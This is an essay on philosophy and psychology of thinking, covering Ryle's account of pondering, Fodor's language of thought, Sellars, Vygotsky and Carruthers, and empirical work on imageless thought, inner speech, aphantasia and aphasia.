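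Ryle does not reduce thinking to something non-mental. He does say there is no further process of thinking once the murmuring goes on in the right circumstances, which may sound reductionist. But those circumstances include the man's trying to find something out, and that already describes somebody with a mind. Ryle's account takes this purpose for granted, so it doesn't explain how a creature made of flesh can try to find something out.

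### What makes it true that he is experimenting?

Ryle's composer hums a few notes "composingly" on Monday, and on Tuesday he hums the same notes with his mind on something else. Ryle's writings suggest several explanations of why only Monday's humming counts as composing, and he doesn't choose between them.

Training and custom play a large part in what Ryle says about words and pennies. They are surely necessary for composing, because a man who had never heard any music could hardly compose. But the composer has the same education and belongs to the same musical tradition on Tuesday, so neither explains what changed overnight.

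The most natural answer is that on Monday he intended to find an ending for the tune. Ryle talks of a "specific heuristic intention", meaning an intention to find something out. But if the intention were a separate event alongside the humming, the Duplicationist would be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that for Ryle the adverb adds an intention without adding an action. That avoids the Duplicationist's view, but it doesn't explain what having an intention is.

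Ryle had given a possible answer in *The Concept of Mind*, where he said that someone who acts carefully is ready to detect and correct lapses, and to repeat and improve on successes. On Monday the composer would have stopped at a wrong note and tried another, whereas on Tuesday he would have hummed straight past it. This readiness explains how he can have been composing even if the telephone rang after four notes, before he had corrected anything. A friend at the piano could test for it by slipping in a wrong note and watching what he does, much as researchers now plant errors in a language model's working to see if it detects them.

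The test isn't perfect. A man with a good ear might wince at a wrong note while thinking about something else, and a tired composer might miss one. Ryle probably would not have minded. We still say that John knows French even if he fails to respond to it when he is drunk or in a panic, and Ryle thought the phrase "knows French" was no less useful for being vague. Jackson similarly takes Ryle to hold that no single reaction is necessary or sufficient for doing something in a certain manner.

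Ryle resisted questions such as why the composer was ready to correct himself on Monday but not on Tuesday. He argued that we know a wire conducts electricity without having discovered anything hidden in it. A theorist who says that our predictions must run on hidden "rails" has inferred the rails from the success of the predictions, and by his own standard this inference needs rails too. Ryle thought this regress would never end. He seems right that we can know a man is ready to correct himself without knowing any neurology. But physicists did eventually explain why copper conducts, and their explanation didn't set off an endless series of others. Presumably something about the composer's brain was also different on Monday. The story of the winks is compatible with such a difference but doesn't identify it.

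The answers fit together if training gives the composer his ability and, on a given day, his intention to compose is just his readiness to use that ability in certain ways. Ryle might have accepted this. He wrote only that pondering depends on a "nexus" of conditions that we can state, and did not say which of them matter most.

### Did style take the place of theory?

Williams thought that by this stage Ryle had no theory left to connect his observations about words with his conclusions about the mind. In 1949 Ryle had relied on the idea that every expression belongs to a category, so that studying our language could show us what kind of thing a belief or a mood is, but he later came to distrust this idea and largely gave it up. For example, Ryle noticed that we can know who stole the jewels but can't "believe who" stole them, and took this to support the claim that knowledge isn't a kind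 of belief. Williams replied that anyone who knows who stole the jewels knows, of some person, that this person stole them, and such knowledge may well be a kind of belief.

Williams criticized Ryle's adverbs just as harshly. Ryle describes *Le Penseur* humming notes "experimentally, suspiciously, cancellingly, rehearsingly, recapitulatingly", and uses the same five adverbs for the man's murmuring as he translates a poem. Williams had liked Ryle very much, but he called the essays "mannered, empty and unconvincing" and thought the mannerisms were a substitute for the missing theory.

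Palmer (1984), in *Ryle Cogitans*, agrees that the collection was poorly received, but he blames the readers. They had listened to Ryle flounder on the topic for years and expected the book to contain nothing they hadn't already absorbed or rejected. Palmer suspects that this expectation kept Williams from reading the essays at all closely. Palmer thinks Ryle took the puzzle about thinking back to his philosophical roots and came to believe that the solution lay there.

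Jackson gives some support to the idea that the adverbs go back to Ryle's earlier work. She connects them with a method he set out in 1932 for rewording sentences whose grammar misleads us. "I forgot my passport" sounds like the report of an act, but the traveller never performed an act of forgetting. So Ryle would have him say that he left it forgetfully. He walked past the dresser, went out of the house and travelled to the airport, all without checking for it. On this reading, the odd adverbs keep us from looking for an act that isn't there.

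That answers the complaint about mannerism well, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about arguments. We can reword a description to leave out a hidden process, but the process may still be going on.

In *Ryle's Last Thoughts on Thinking* (1982), Thomas Goudge recalled that his 1972 review of Ryle's *Collected Papers* had picked out the half-dozen papers on thinking, including "The Thinking of Thoughts", as the most impressive in the collection. Williams was disappointed, but the essays he reviewed all came later. His criticism was of what Ryle did with the idea afterwards, and it applies less to the earlier example of the boys who wink.

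### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

Many philosophers have classed Ryle as a mild behaviourist. On their reading, he thought we could translate any statement about a person's mind, without loss, into statements about what she would do in various circumstances. "She thinks it will rain" would mean that she would take an umbrella if she went out, would bring in the washing, and so on. Translations like this don't work. She might enjoy getting wet, so we have to add "unless she wants to get wet", which is another statement about her mind. The list of exceptions would also be endless.

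Julia Tanney, who introduced the 2009 edition of *The Concept of Mind* and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Ryle, believes that he never proposed such translations. On her reading, when he described what vain people say and do, he was reminding readers how we settle an argument about whether someone is vain, not claiming that vanity is nothing but a list of performances. She also points out that, for Ryle, a person can show a belief by imagining things, which someone may do while sitting still with his hand on his chin. Benham's *Ryle and the Para-mechanical* reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that logical behaviourists want to reduce the mind to behaviour and Ryle did not.

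This must be right about the later papers, where the Reductionist is one of Ryle's two opponents. It is less clear for *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Williams accepted that Ryle had never meant to deny conscious inner life, but thought the book's brisk, commonsensical tone gave the impression that he did.

A. J. Ayer's essay "An Honest Ghost?" raised the worry that Ryle, by allowing for dreams and silent talk, had let a kind of ghost back in. One reply is that a few secret thoughts don't make every thought secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that a person can describe her dreams only because she has learned a language whose words have public standards of use. But the entry concedes that sometimes only the thinker can say whether she is pondering or letting her mind wander.

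*Le Penseur* may well be in that position. We can't hear him murmur, so we can't hear him stop and correct himself. This kind of hiddenness is acceptable, since he can tell us about it afterwards and could have muttered aloud. But the comparison with the boys is imperfect. A camera could have recorded their eyelids moving, whereas "He is murmuring in his head" already mentions something in his mind, so it isn't a thin description of that sort. Ryle has told us what turns murmuring into pondering, but we might still want to know what silent murmuring is.

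Ryle seems to have felt the difficulty. In his late essays he became interested in verbs for deliberately not doing something, such as "hide", "abstain" and "diet". A man can be busy keeping a secret without moving at all. Perhaps talking silently to oneself is likewise partly holding back talk. But a man can hold his tongue all evening without thinking anything over, so holding back can be only part of it. And if somebody ever ponders with no words, tunes or pictures in his head and no bricks in his hands, "experimentally" has no verb to modify.

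## Could thinking be unspoken sentences in the brain?

Suppose the man on the rock is thinking hard, but no words, tunes or pictures are going through his head. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that there might still be sentences in the man's brain. They would not be in English, and he would not hear them, even in his head.

Fodor knew that Ryle's arguments threatened his own approach. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, names Ryle as a target of two of Fodor's books. Fodor found it hard to think of any area of cognitive psychology (roughly, the study of the mind as a processor of information) to which Ryle's arguments would not apply. If it was a mistake to explain behaviour by underlying psychological mechanisms, he wrote, "I'm in trouble". Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and Cognitive Science*, quotes this admission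 and argues that Fodor never got out of trouble.

### The chef and his recipe

The argument that worried Fodor is about what makes an action intelligent. Ryle used the name "intellectualist legend" for the idea that anyone who acts intelligently first considers some proposition about how to act and then puts it into practice. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook by it, and a chess player must run over the rules and tactical maxims before she can make a good move. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, explains that Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true came out of his criticism of this legend.

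Ryle agreed that people often plan before they act. He denied that they always have to. A witty man can make good jokes and spot bad ones without being able to give anybody a recipe for them, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. A believer in the legend could reply that the witty man does consider some rules, but too quickly to notice. Ryle's main objection works even against this reply:

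1. Suppose that someone acts intelligently only if she has first thought intelligently about how to act.
2. Thinking about how to act is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So she can think intelligently about how to act only if she has first thought intelligently about how to do that thinking.
4. The same goes for this earlier thinking, and for whatever thinking came before it, without end.
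5. Nobody can get through an endless series of preparations, so nobody would ever act intelligently.
6. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle illustrates the problem with a hero who is about to swim out to a drowning man. According to the legend, the hero first calls a moral maxim to mind. But he already needs good sense to think of a relevant maxim rather than a cooking recipe. He also needs it to apply the maxim, because maxims are general and can't cover every detail of the case. Similarly, a soldier who agrees with Clausewitz's principles must also be able to apply them to be a shrewd general.

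The philosopher Carl Ginet objected in 1975 that we can use our knowledge of a fact without first considering it. When I turn the knob and push to leave a room, I use my knowledge that this opens the door, but I don't formulate any proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on Ryle, it's doubtful that this explains anything, since "he knew that turning the knob would open it" may just be another way of saying that he knew how to open the door. Ginet's example does seem to show that the regress argument doesn't refute intellectualists who say that skills consist of knowledge of facts but don't claim that we must think before using them. This doesn't help Fodor, because his account does require something to happen in the brain before the person acts.

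### An office full of clerks

Fodor described how he thought people decide what to do, at least some of the time. For example, a woman sees dark clouds as she leaves the house and believes she can take her umbrella or leave it. She works out what would probably happen in each case, ranks these outcomes, and acts on the ranking and the probabilities. Fodor thought something like this happens whenever people act rationally, whether or not they notice it. But working out consequences seems to take intelligence, so we seem to need a little person inside the woman's head to do it, and another inside that little person's head.

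The usual reply is that the little people can be stupider at each level down. Suppose an office adds up the carpenter's shelves. The manager can add any two numbers, but only because one clerk adds single digits and another remembers what to carry. The first clerk could use a printed table of a hundred sums, and a few electrical switches could look up the sums instead. Nobody in the office then needs any intelligence, but the office can still add seventeen and eighteen. Fodor and Dennett can therefore accept that something must happen before an intelligent action but deny that it must itself be intelligent, which stops the regress. In his review of Fodor's book, which Tanney quotes, Dennett wrote that in a computer "a command to dig goes straight to the shovel", with no middleman who has to understand it and obey, though he added that there is a lot of switching machinery on the way.

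Fodor made the same point with the two kinds of language a computer uses. A programmer writes in a language the computer must translate into its own machine language. The machine language needs no translation, because engineers have built the computer so that each formula in that language corresponds to a physical state or operation.

Tanney accepts, for the sake of argument, that this might stop the regress, but she thinks it leaves us with no reason to believe in the clerks. Fodor had admitted that angels might be rational by reflex, so he couldn't say that being rational *means* deliberating first. He said only that something like deliberation was "empirically necessary" for creatures like us. His account had seemed plausible because we all recognise deliberating as something we sometimes do. Once switches replace the deliberator, she argues, little is left of that activity.

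Fodor thought that Ryle had confused two questions, what a claim means and what causes it to be true. His example was the slogan that Wheaties, an American cereal, is the breakfast of champions. One explanation of why it is the breakfast of champions is that quite a lot of champions eat it, which is what the slogan means. Another might be that it contains vitamins that help people win. Both can be true, so a philosopher who gives the first explanation shouldn't tell a scientist to stop looking for the second. Tanney replies that champions may eat Wheaties because the manufacturer pays them to, in which case analysing the cereal wouldn't reveal the cause.

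She also argues that rules, unlike causes, let us identify mistakes. As a child she put a cup of milk into a cookie mixture when the recipe called for a tablespoon. The recipe shows what she did wrong, but a law of nature can't, because nothing ever breaks one. A row of switches that gives thirty-six as the sum of seventeen and eighteen obeys the laws of physics just as well as one that gives thirty-five. We have to know what adding is before we can call thirty-six a mistake.

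This seems to be the best answer available to a follower of Ryle. The clerks could explain how the carpenter can add, but they wouldn't explain what we mean when we say that he is calculating and the actor isn't. Tanney goes too far, however, when she compares the psychologist to a Martian who takes a chess bishop to his laboratory to find out why it moves diagonally. The bishop moves diagonally because of the rules of chess, whatever it is made of. But a blow to the head can leave the carpenter unable to add while the rules of arithmetic stay the same, so something in his head must be part of the explanation.

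### Sentences that nobody hears

Fodor believed that we think in a mental language, often called Mentalese, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. On this view, someone who believes that whales are mammals has a sentence in her brain with that meaning, and the sentence contains one part that means *whale* and another that means *mammal*. William of Ockham worked out a detailed theory of this kind around 1323.

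Mentalese is compositional, in that a sentence's meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts but mean different things because the parts are arranged differently.

Fodor added that the brain computes with these sentences by responding only to their form. Imagine a machine with one instruction: when it finds the mark "&" between two strings of symbols, it writes out the first string by itself. The machine doesn't need to know that "&" means "and". If we feed it a true sentence meaning "it is raining and it is cold", it will produce a true sentence meaning "it is raining". So a purely physical device can get from one truth to another. Fodor used this to explain how a brain that merely obeys the laws of physics can reason sensibly. (His critics worried that if the form of a thought does all the work, its meaning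 makes no difference to what the thinker does. Fodor put a lot of effort into answering them, but many philosophers think he failed.)

The best-known argument for Mentalese starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. By contrast, a tourist who has memorized a whole Polish question from a phrasebook may be able to ask where the station is without being able to say that the station is here. If thoughts also had no separate parts, we would expect to meet people who could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. We don't meet such people, which is easy to explain if we build our thoughts from parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that Fodor and Gilbert Harman borrowed this way of arguing from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had applied it to language.

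Sentences also have an advantage over images. A map can show that the pub is on Mill Lane, but it is hard to see how it could show that the pub is either on Mill Lane or on Church Street. Leaving the pub off the map doesn't show that there is no pub, since the map may be incomplete. We have thoughts like these all the time, so we can't do all of our thinking in maps or pictures. Fodor accepted that we do some of it that way.

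The argument from abilities that come together depends on the claim that nothing else explains them. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn considered neural networks, in which many simple units excite or inhibit one another. They argued that one could build a network that can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John, so networks as such don't explain why every thinker can do both. Some defenders of networks replied that a pattern of activity spread over many units can have a structure the network uses, even without separate parts like the words in a sentence. Others thought that people's abilities come together less consistently than Fodor supposed.

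Since then, networks have become far more capable. Rothschild (2024) quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers in *Language and Thought*, who wrote in 2002 that they had had only limited success, mostly in recognising patterns. Rothschild points out that nobody can dismiss them like this any more, because language models are neural networks. Engineers evidently don't have to build Mentalese into a system for it to draw sensible inferences on many subjects. Training may still have produced something similar inside the network, and we would have to examine its activations to find out.

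Fodor's theory is consistent with the observation that we often notice no inner words, because Mentalese has no sounds and a thinker doesn't listen to it or interpret it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, thinking is not "talking to oneself" in Mentalese. So Ryle's architect could have a quiet mind as he moves his toy bricks and still have Mentalese sentences in his brain. But this also means that nobody can support the theory by reporting what goes through her head, so its defenders have to show that it explains people's abilities better than rival theories do.

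Mentalese isn't a ghost either, since its sentences are events or states in the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* quotes Fodor's complaint that "confusing mentalism with dualism is the original sin of the Wittgensteinian tradition". By mentalism he meant explaining what people do by their inner mental states, which doesn't require an immaterial soul. This answers an objection to souls, but not Ryle's wider objection to hidden causes of any kind.

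### Sentences in boxes

Fodor can say that the actor and the carpenter differ because the carpenter's brain is adding while the actor's is recalling a line. But could the same Mentalese sentence occur both in someone who believes it and in someone who doesn't?

According to Fodor's theory, thinking has to involve unspoken sentences in the brain. If I believe that it will rain and you merely hope so, we both have a sentence that means "it will rain". Philosophers say that mine is in my "belief box" and yours is in your "desire box". To say that a sentence is in the belief box is to say that it has a certain role, such as serving as a premise when I reason and helping to get me to pick up an umbrella, not that it is in a particular place in the brain. So Fodor agrees with Ryle that a list of someone's sentences wouldn't tell us what she was thinking, because we would also need to know the role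 of each sentence. He could say that the words a ponderer has only "on approval" are sentences whose role is to be tried out.

Dennett described a case of what seems to be a belief without a sentence. A programmer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". Fodor's defenders answer that a system can follow a rule without containing a sentence that states it, so long as it never consults the rule. Fodor also allowed that you believed there were no elephants on Jupiter before anyone asked, although you presumably had no sentence in your head saying so.

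These answers bring Fodor close to Ryle's view of belief as a disposition. His theory requires sentences in the brain only when a thought occurs and affects what happens next, as when the chess player works out her move.

Another regress arises over how children learn to talk. Fodor thought that a child learns the word "cat" by testing the hypothesis that it refers to cats, and that she states this hypothesis to herself in Mentalese. If she learned Mentalese the same way, she needed a third language to state hypotheses in, then a fourth, and so on. Fodor answered that nobody learns Mentalese, because it is innate. People found this implausible, since it seems to mean that we have an innate word for carburettors. By "innate" Fodor only meant that we don't learn the word, and he accepted that we may need some experience of engines before we acquire it. Tanney asks why he didn't stop the regress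 at English. If we can use Mentalese without first stating rules for it, perhaps children can pick up English through training and practice, without stating rules for that either. Fodor says that English is different because we learn it, but this assumes that learning has to mean testing hypotheses, which Tanney doubts.

### The myth of Jones

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars also believed in inner sentences, but he argued for them differently. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he imagined ancestors of ours, whom he called Rylean. They can talk about public objects and about one another's behaviour and dispositions, but they have no idea that anybody has inner thoughts. Then a genius called Jones notices that people behave intelligently even when they aren't speaking. He suggests that something like speech goes on inside them and produces their talk when they do speak.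 Jones uses speech as a model, as a physicist might use bouncing balls as a model for the molecules of a gas, and doesn't claim that people have tiny tongues in their heads.

At first people use Jones's theory to explain what others do. Later he teaches them to say what they themselves are thinking, without looking at their own behaviour for evidence. After enough practice, it feels as if they had known about their thoughts all along.

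Sellars gives a good answer to Ryle's objection that teachers and magistrates couldn't be talking about hidden events when they use mental words. They could be, because they learned a theory of such events as children and behaviour is their evidence for it. Sellars can accept that we explain the word "thought" in terms of speech and still hold that thoughts cause what people say.

The actor is more of a problem for him. Jones's model is meaningful speech, not noises, so an inner version of the carpenter's sum would have to resemble the sum as the carpenter says it, not as the actor does. To say what the inner version is like, we first need to know how the carpenter's speech differs from the actor's, and for that we may have to return to Ryle's account of what each is doing. It is also hard to see why speech should be the right model for Mozart's composing.

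### Talking to oneself

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky was more interested in the inner speech that people do notice. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he argued that children first talk with other people, then talk aloud to themselves while they play or solve problems, and finally talk to themselves silently. He thought the talking aloud turned into inner speech, whereas the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had described it earlier, thought it faded as children became more sociable. Vygotsky found that children talked to themselves more when he made a task harder, for example by leaving a child who was drawing without the pencil he needed. This suggests that the talk helped them cope.

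Speech gets shorter as it turns inward. Vygotsky compared it to what people say at a tram stop. When the tram appears, someone just says "coming" instead of "the tram we are all waiting for is coming", because everybody knows what they are waiting for. When I talk to myself, I usually know what I am talking about, so I can leave out even more.

Like Ryle, Vygotsky put talking aloud before silent talk. He accepted that somebody can silently recite a poem learned by heart without thinking, and that some practical thinking, such as using tools, doesn't depend on speech. He pictured thought and speech as two overlapping circles. He also believed that a thought isn't finished until we find words for it, which is close to Ryle's idea that a ponderer's words don't express a view he has already reached. So Vygotsky was explaining where one way of thinking comes from, and didn't hold the procession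 view. Knowing that this way of thinking began as conversation helps explain why so much of our pondering sounds like one, but it doesn't tell us what makes a particular silent sentence part of a piece of thinking rather than recitation.

### Deciding to take the train

Carruthers has argued both for and against the view that inner speech is sometimes itself a thought. In *Language, Thought and Consciousness* (1996), he argued that some conscious thinking is inner speech. He later suggested that sentences let us combine information that different parts of the mind handle separately.

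Rothschild has since found support for a similar idea in language models. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. He thinks this is because language leaves so much out. A thirty-second video, at the quality of a very poor video call, takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. It is much easier to predict what will happen next from a few well-chosen facts than from millions of pixels. This is some reason to think that language is a good medium for reasoning. But Rothschild accepts that how far language shapes human abilities is still an open question, and language could be useful for thinking without being what thinking consists of.

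In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers argued that a sentence in inner speech is never itself a judgement or a decision. Suppose a commuter says to herself, "I'll take the train". If this sentence were her decision, it should settle what she does. But Carruthers thinks it leads her to take the train only with the help of further mental processes, such as believing that she has made up her mind and wanting to stick to her decision. On his view, she has to interpret the sentence much as she would interpret someone else's words. She can't observe the thinking that settles what she does, so she can be wrong about what she has decided.

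Carruthers therefore agrees with Ryle that we aren't infallible about our own minds, but his argument about decisions seems too quick. When Ryle's statesman signs the treaty, his signature ends the war only because parliaments and armies will act on it, but we still count the signing as what ended the war. Perhaps the commuter likewise decides *by* saying "I'll take the train", because she habitually does what she tells herself she will do. Carruthers could reply that the cases differ because her sentence needs further mental work to take effect, and that work might lead her not to take the train. This would be a good reply if such work were always needed, but a settled habit of keeping to her word might be enough.

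### What would count against each theory

Ryle argued that the same words can occur without the thinking, that thinking can occur without words, that no ingredient is common to all thinking, and that someone who is pondering is only trying out the words they use. Different theories face different objections from this list.

| | What thinking is | What would count against it | What it must answer in Ryle |
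|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Computation over Mentalese sentences in the brain | A better explanation of why abilities come together, without sentence-like parts | That thinking has no common ingredient, since composing a symphony doesn't look like handling sentences |
| Sellars | Inner episodes that we understand on the model of meaningful speech | A good explanation of silent intelligent behaviour that needs no such episodes | That the same words can occur without the thinking, and that some thinking has no words |
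| Vygotsky | Partly conversation that has turned inward, and partly thinking without speech | Children who talk silently to themselves before they can talk with others | That the same words can occur without the thinking, as in reciting |
| Carruthers in 2011 | Unconscious judging and deciding, with inner speech as a cue | A silent sentence that settles what someone does without further mental work | That trying out words on approval is already thinking, and not just a cue to it |

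These theories also make different predictions about someone who loses her language after a stroke. Fodor would expect her Mentalese to survive, so she might reason as well as ever. On Vygotsky's view, she would lose the thinking she used to do in words but might still be able to use tools and solve practical problems. If Carruthers's 1996 view is right, she would lose some of her conscious thinking along with her language.

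## Do people think without words or images?

Ryle's architect may have been muttering to himself as he moved his toy bricks, so psychologists have looked for clearer cases of thinking without words or images. They have asked people what was going through their heads, paralysed volunteers with drugs, and tested people who lost their language after a stroke.

### Reports of imageless thought

In the first decade of the twentieth century, Oswald Külpe and his colleagues at the University of Würzburg in Germany gave one another small problems, then immediately described what they had experienced. In an early experiment, an observer lifted two weights and said which was heavier. He could report how the weights felt, and perhaps a stray word or picture, but the answer came without any experience he could identify as the judging. In later experiments the observers answered harder questions, and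 they often reported a definite thought with no image.

Edward Titchener, who ran the psychology laboratory at Cornell University, didn't believe in imageless thoughts. He held that every experience consists of sensations, images and feelings, and that the Würzburg observers had overlooked some faint ones. His own imagery was so vivid that the word "meaning" gave him a picture of the blue-grey tip of a scoop. Observers in his laboratory reported images and bodily sensations where those in Würzburg had reported none.

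Both groups were small, and most of the observers were psychologists who knew what their colleagues expected to find. When the two laboratories disagreed, nobody could check who was right. Perhaps both groups described their own experience correctly, and their experiences differed.

### Watson's theory and Smith's curare

John B. Watson, the American founder of behaviourism, wanted psychologists to give up such reports. He suggested that thinking is largely talking to oneself, with movements of the throat and tongue too slight to see. If he was right, a drug that stopped all of these movements should also stop the thinking.

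The anaesthetist Scott Smith took such a drug, though not to test Watson. According to *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, an episode of the podcast Curious Clinicians, he disliked doctors paralysing patients without sedating them. On 10 January 1946, his colleagues gave him a purified extract of curare, a South American arrow poison. They recorded his brain waves to confirm that he was awake, and stood ready to put a tube down his throat because the drug also stops the breathing muscles. In their 1947 report, Smith said that he had been fully conscious throughout and could recall what had happened around him.

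Smith was only one man, and it takes less thought to remember what happened in a room than to solve a problem. Later volunteers did more. *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010) quotes a study by Topulos, Lansing and Banzett, who blocked their volunteers' muscles completely and saw no impairment of their ability to think and make decisions. When the experimenter misunderstood an answer, the volunteers noticed and corrected the mistake. They also worked through a questionnaire with many branches to explain what they needed. (Anaesthetists can let a paralysed person signal by tightening a cuff around one arm beforehand, which keeps the drug out of the hand.)

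These results are strong evidence against Watson's theory. The brain may have gone on sending commands to the throat, but if those commands were the thinking, then the thinking was in the brain and not in the muscles, where Watson had wanted to put it. The experiments don't count against the view that thinking is inner speech, since Smith may have been talking silently to himself the whole time.

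### Beeps at random moments

Since the 1970s the American psychologist Russell Hurlburt has tried to make reports of experience more trustworthy. *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* describes his method. A participant goes about her day wearing a device that beeps at random, about six times in three hours. At each beep she notes what she was experiencing just before it. Within a day, investigators interview her about each moment, first asking what, if anything, she was experiencing. They repeat this on several days, and she gets better at describing her experience.

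Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used the method with 30 college students and collected ten moments from each. Inner speech, inner seeing, feelings and attention to some sensation each turned up in about a quarter of the moments. So did what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, in which a person has a particular thought without being aware of any words, images or other symbols. One participant was wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck. She wasn't saying the question to herself or picturing either vehicle, but she knew exactly what she was wondering.

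The students also differed a great deal from one another, which makes it easier to believe that the observers in both Würzburg and Cornell were telling the truth.

Inner speech may be rarer than many people suppose. *Inner Speech*, a research review, describes an earlier study in which students filled in a short questionnaire at each beep and reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time. The figure from Hurlburt's interviews is usually 20 to 25 per cent. Hurlburt (2021) distrusts the higher figures because people who believe they talk to themselves constantly may tick the box for it without carefully considering what they were doing at the beep.

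But the interviews might also put ideas into people's heads. A student who has spent several afternoons with researchers interested in unsymbolised thinking may start to find it. The researchers try to prevent this by asking open questions and encouraging reports of every kind. *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?* adds that they don't ask anyone to break an experience into elements, as the old laboratories did. These precautions seem sensible, but the main difficulty remains because, as *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out, objective evidence can't confirm most of the reports.

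In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) acknowledge that many people, including specialists in consciousness, think unsymbolised thinking is impossible, but they maintain that it isn't just half-formed inner speech or a vague image. The philosophers Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique have suggested that the processes that produce inner speech may also produce unsymbolised thinking, but without the experience of sound or articulation. In *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, Gregory (2018) finds this explanation attractive but calls the phenomenon intriguing "if real". If Vicente and Martínez-Manrique are right, the brain of the woman waiting for her friend may have been putting a sentence together even though she experienced no words. People's reports at the beeps are therefore some evidence that they can think without *experiencing* words, but the reports don't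 show whether the brain is using language in some way that people don't notice.

### People who report little inner speech

If some people rarely talk to themselves, we can ask what they do badly as a result. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, started with 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about inner speech. They recruited 47 people with high scores and 46 with low ones, and gave them four tasks:

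- They saw five written words one at a time and then typed them in order. Some of the lists had words that sound alike, such as "bought", "sort" and "taut".
- They saw two pictures, for example of a bone and a cone, and judged whether the names rhymed.
- They alternated between adding three to a number and subtracting three from the next, sometimes with nothing on the screen to remind them whose turn it was.
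- They judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People usually take longer to tell two different cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog, and the researchers wondered whether silently naming the animals helps to cause this.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the right place, dissimilar words | 4.19 of 5 | 3.69 of 5 | Yes, over all lists together |
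| Words in the right place, similar-sounding words | 3.43 of 5 | 3.02 of 5 | Yes, over all lists together |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, correct | 92.0% | 84.5% | Yes, over all pairs together |
| Rhymes with different spelling, correct | 83.8% | 77.8% | Yes, over all pairs together |
| Alternating sums without a reminder, correct | 94.6% | 93.2% | No |
| Cats and dogs, correct | 95.6% | 95.5% | No |

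People with less inner speech remembered fewer words and made more mistakes about rhymes, though they weren't reliably slower at rhyming. But those among them who said they had talked aloud during these two tasks did about as well as people with more inner speech. Saying the words seems to have helped about as much aloud as silently, which fits Ryle's view that silence isn't essential to thinking.

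The result for alternating sums is more surprising, because earlier experiments suggested that people use inner speech to keep track of what to do next. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped with the index finger for one task and the middle finger for the other. If they did this instead of saying "add" and "subtract", tapping may be enough to keep track of the task. However, the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences, so we can't conclude that the groups were equally good at switching.

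The researchers called the absence of inner speech anendophasia, but many people in their low group did report some. They hadn't registered their analyses in advance, and they accept that another factor, such as participants' conscientiousness, might explain the differences. Lind (2025) concluded in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* that neither this study nor earlier work gives compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. The criticism is fair, since even sampling by beeps would need many beeps to show a complete absence. Someone who uses inner speech a tenth of the time has about a one-in-three chance of reporting none across ten beeps.

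Hurlburt replied to both sides in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026). He treats having no inner speech as a fact about someone's experience, and distinguishes faithfully describing an experience from validating a psychological construct. If he is right, low scores at rhyming can't show that a person never has inner speech. But we could test whether inner speech is necessary for a particular task without finding such a person, by looking for moments when people do the task without it.

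### People who report no imagery

Some people say that they can't picture anything in the mind's eye. Researchers call this aphantasia, and it gives Hume's version of the procession view an obvious problem, since people with aphantasia can evidently think. Do they do anything worse than other people? The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, mentions a study linking aphantasia to poorer recall of personal experiences. But according to a 2021 paper by Keogh and colleagues, people with aphantasia can hold as much in visual working memory as others, and hold it as accurately, by using a different strategy. (Visual working memory is what we use to keep a pattern in mind for a few seconds after it disappears.)

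People with aphantasia might have images like everyone else's and just describe them differently. Researchers have begun to look for physical signs that don't depend on people's descriptions, and one group has proposed using the pupil's response to light. We could use such a test to find out whether someone's imagery is weak, but it would be harder to rule out that their brain uses something like a picture without their noticing, just as it may use words.

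Nedergaard and Lupyan report that people who score low on both inner speech and visual imagery often say they "think in concepts", but acknowledge that it isn't clear what this means. Perhaps these people mean only that they know what they are thinking and can't find any words or pictures in it.

### Calculating without language

People's reports of their experience can't show whether they are using language without noticing it, but brain damage can sometimes remove language itself, a loss called aphasia. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men had severe trouble with grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the answer depends on which part they do first. The New York Times (2024) reports that people with aphasia can also recognize that if 123 goes with 321, then 456 goes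 with 654.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, bring together many cases of people who have lost much of their ability to use words and grammar but can still plan, reason about causes, solve logical problems and understand what somebody else believes. The researchers who studied these people checked that they had lost language itself, not just the ability to hear or move their mouths.

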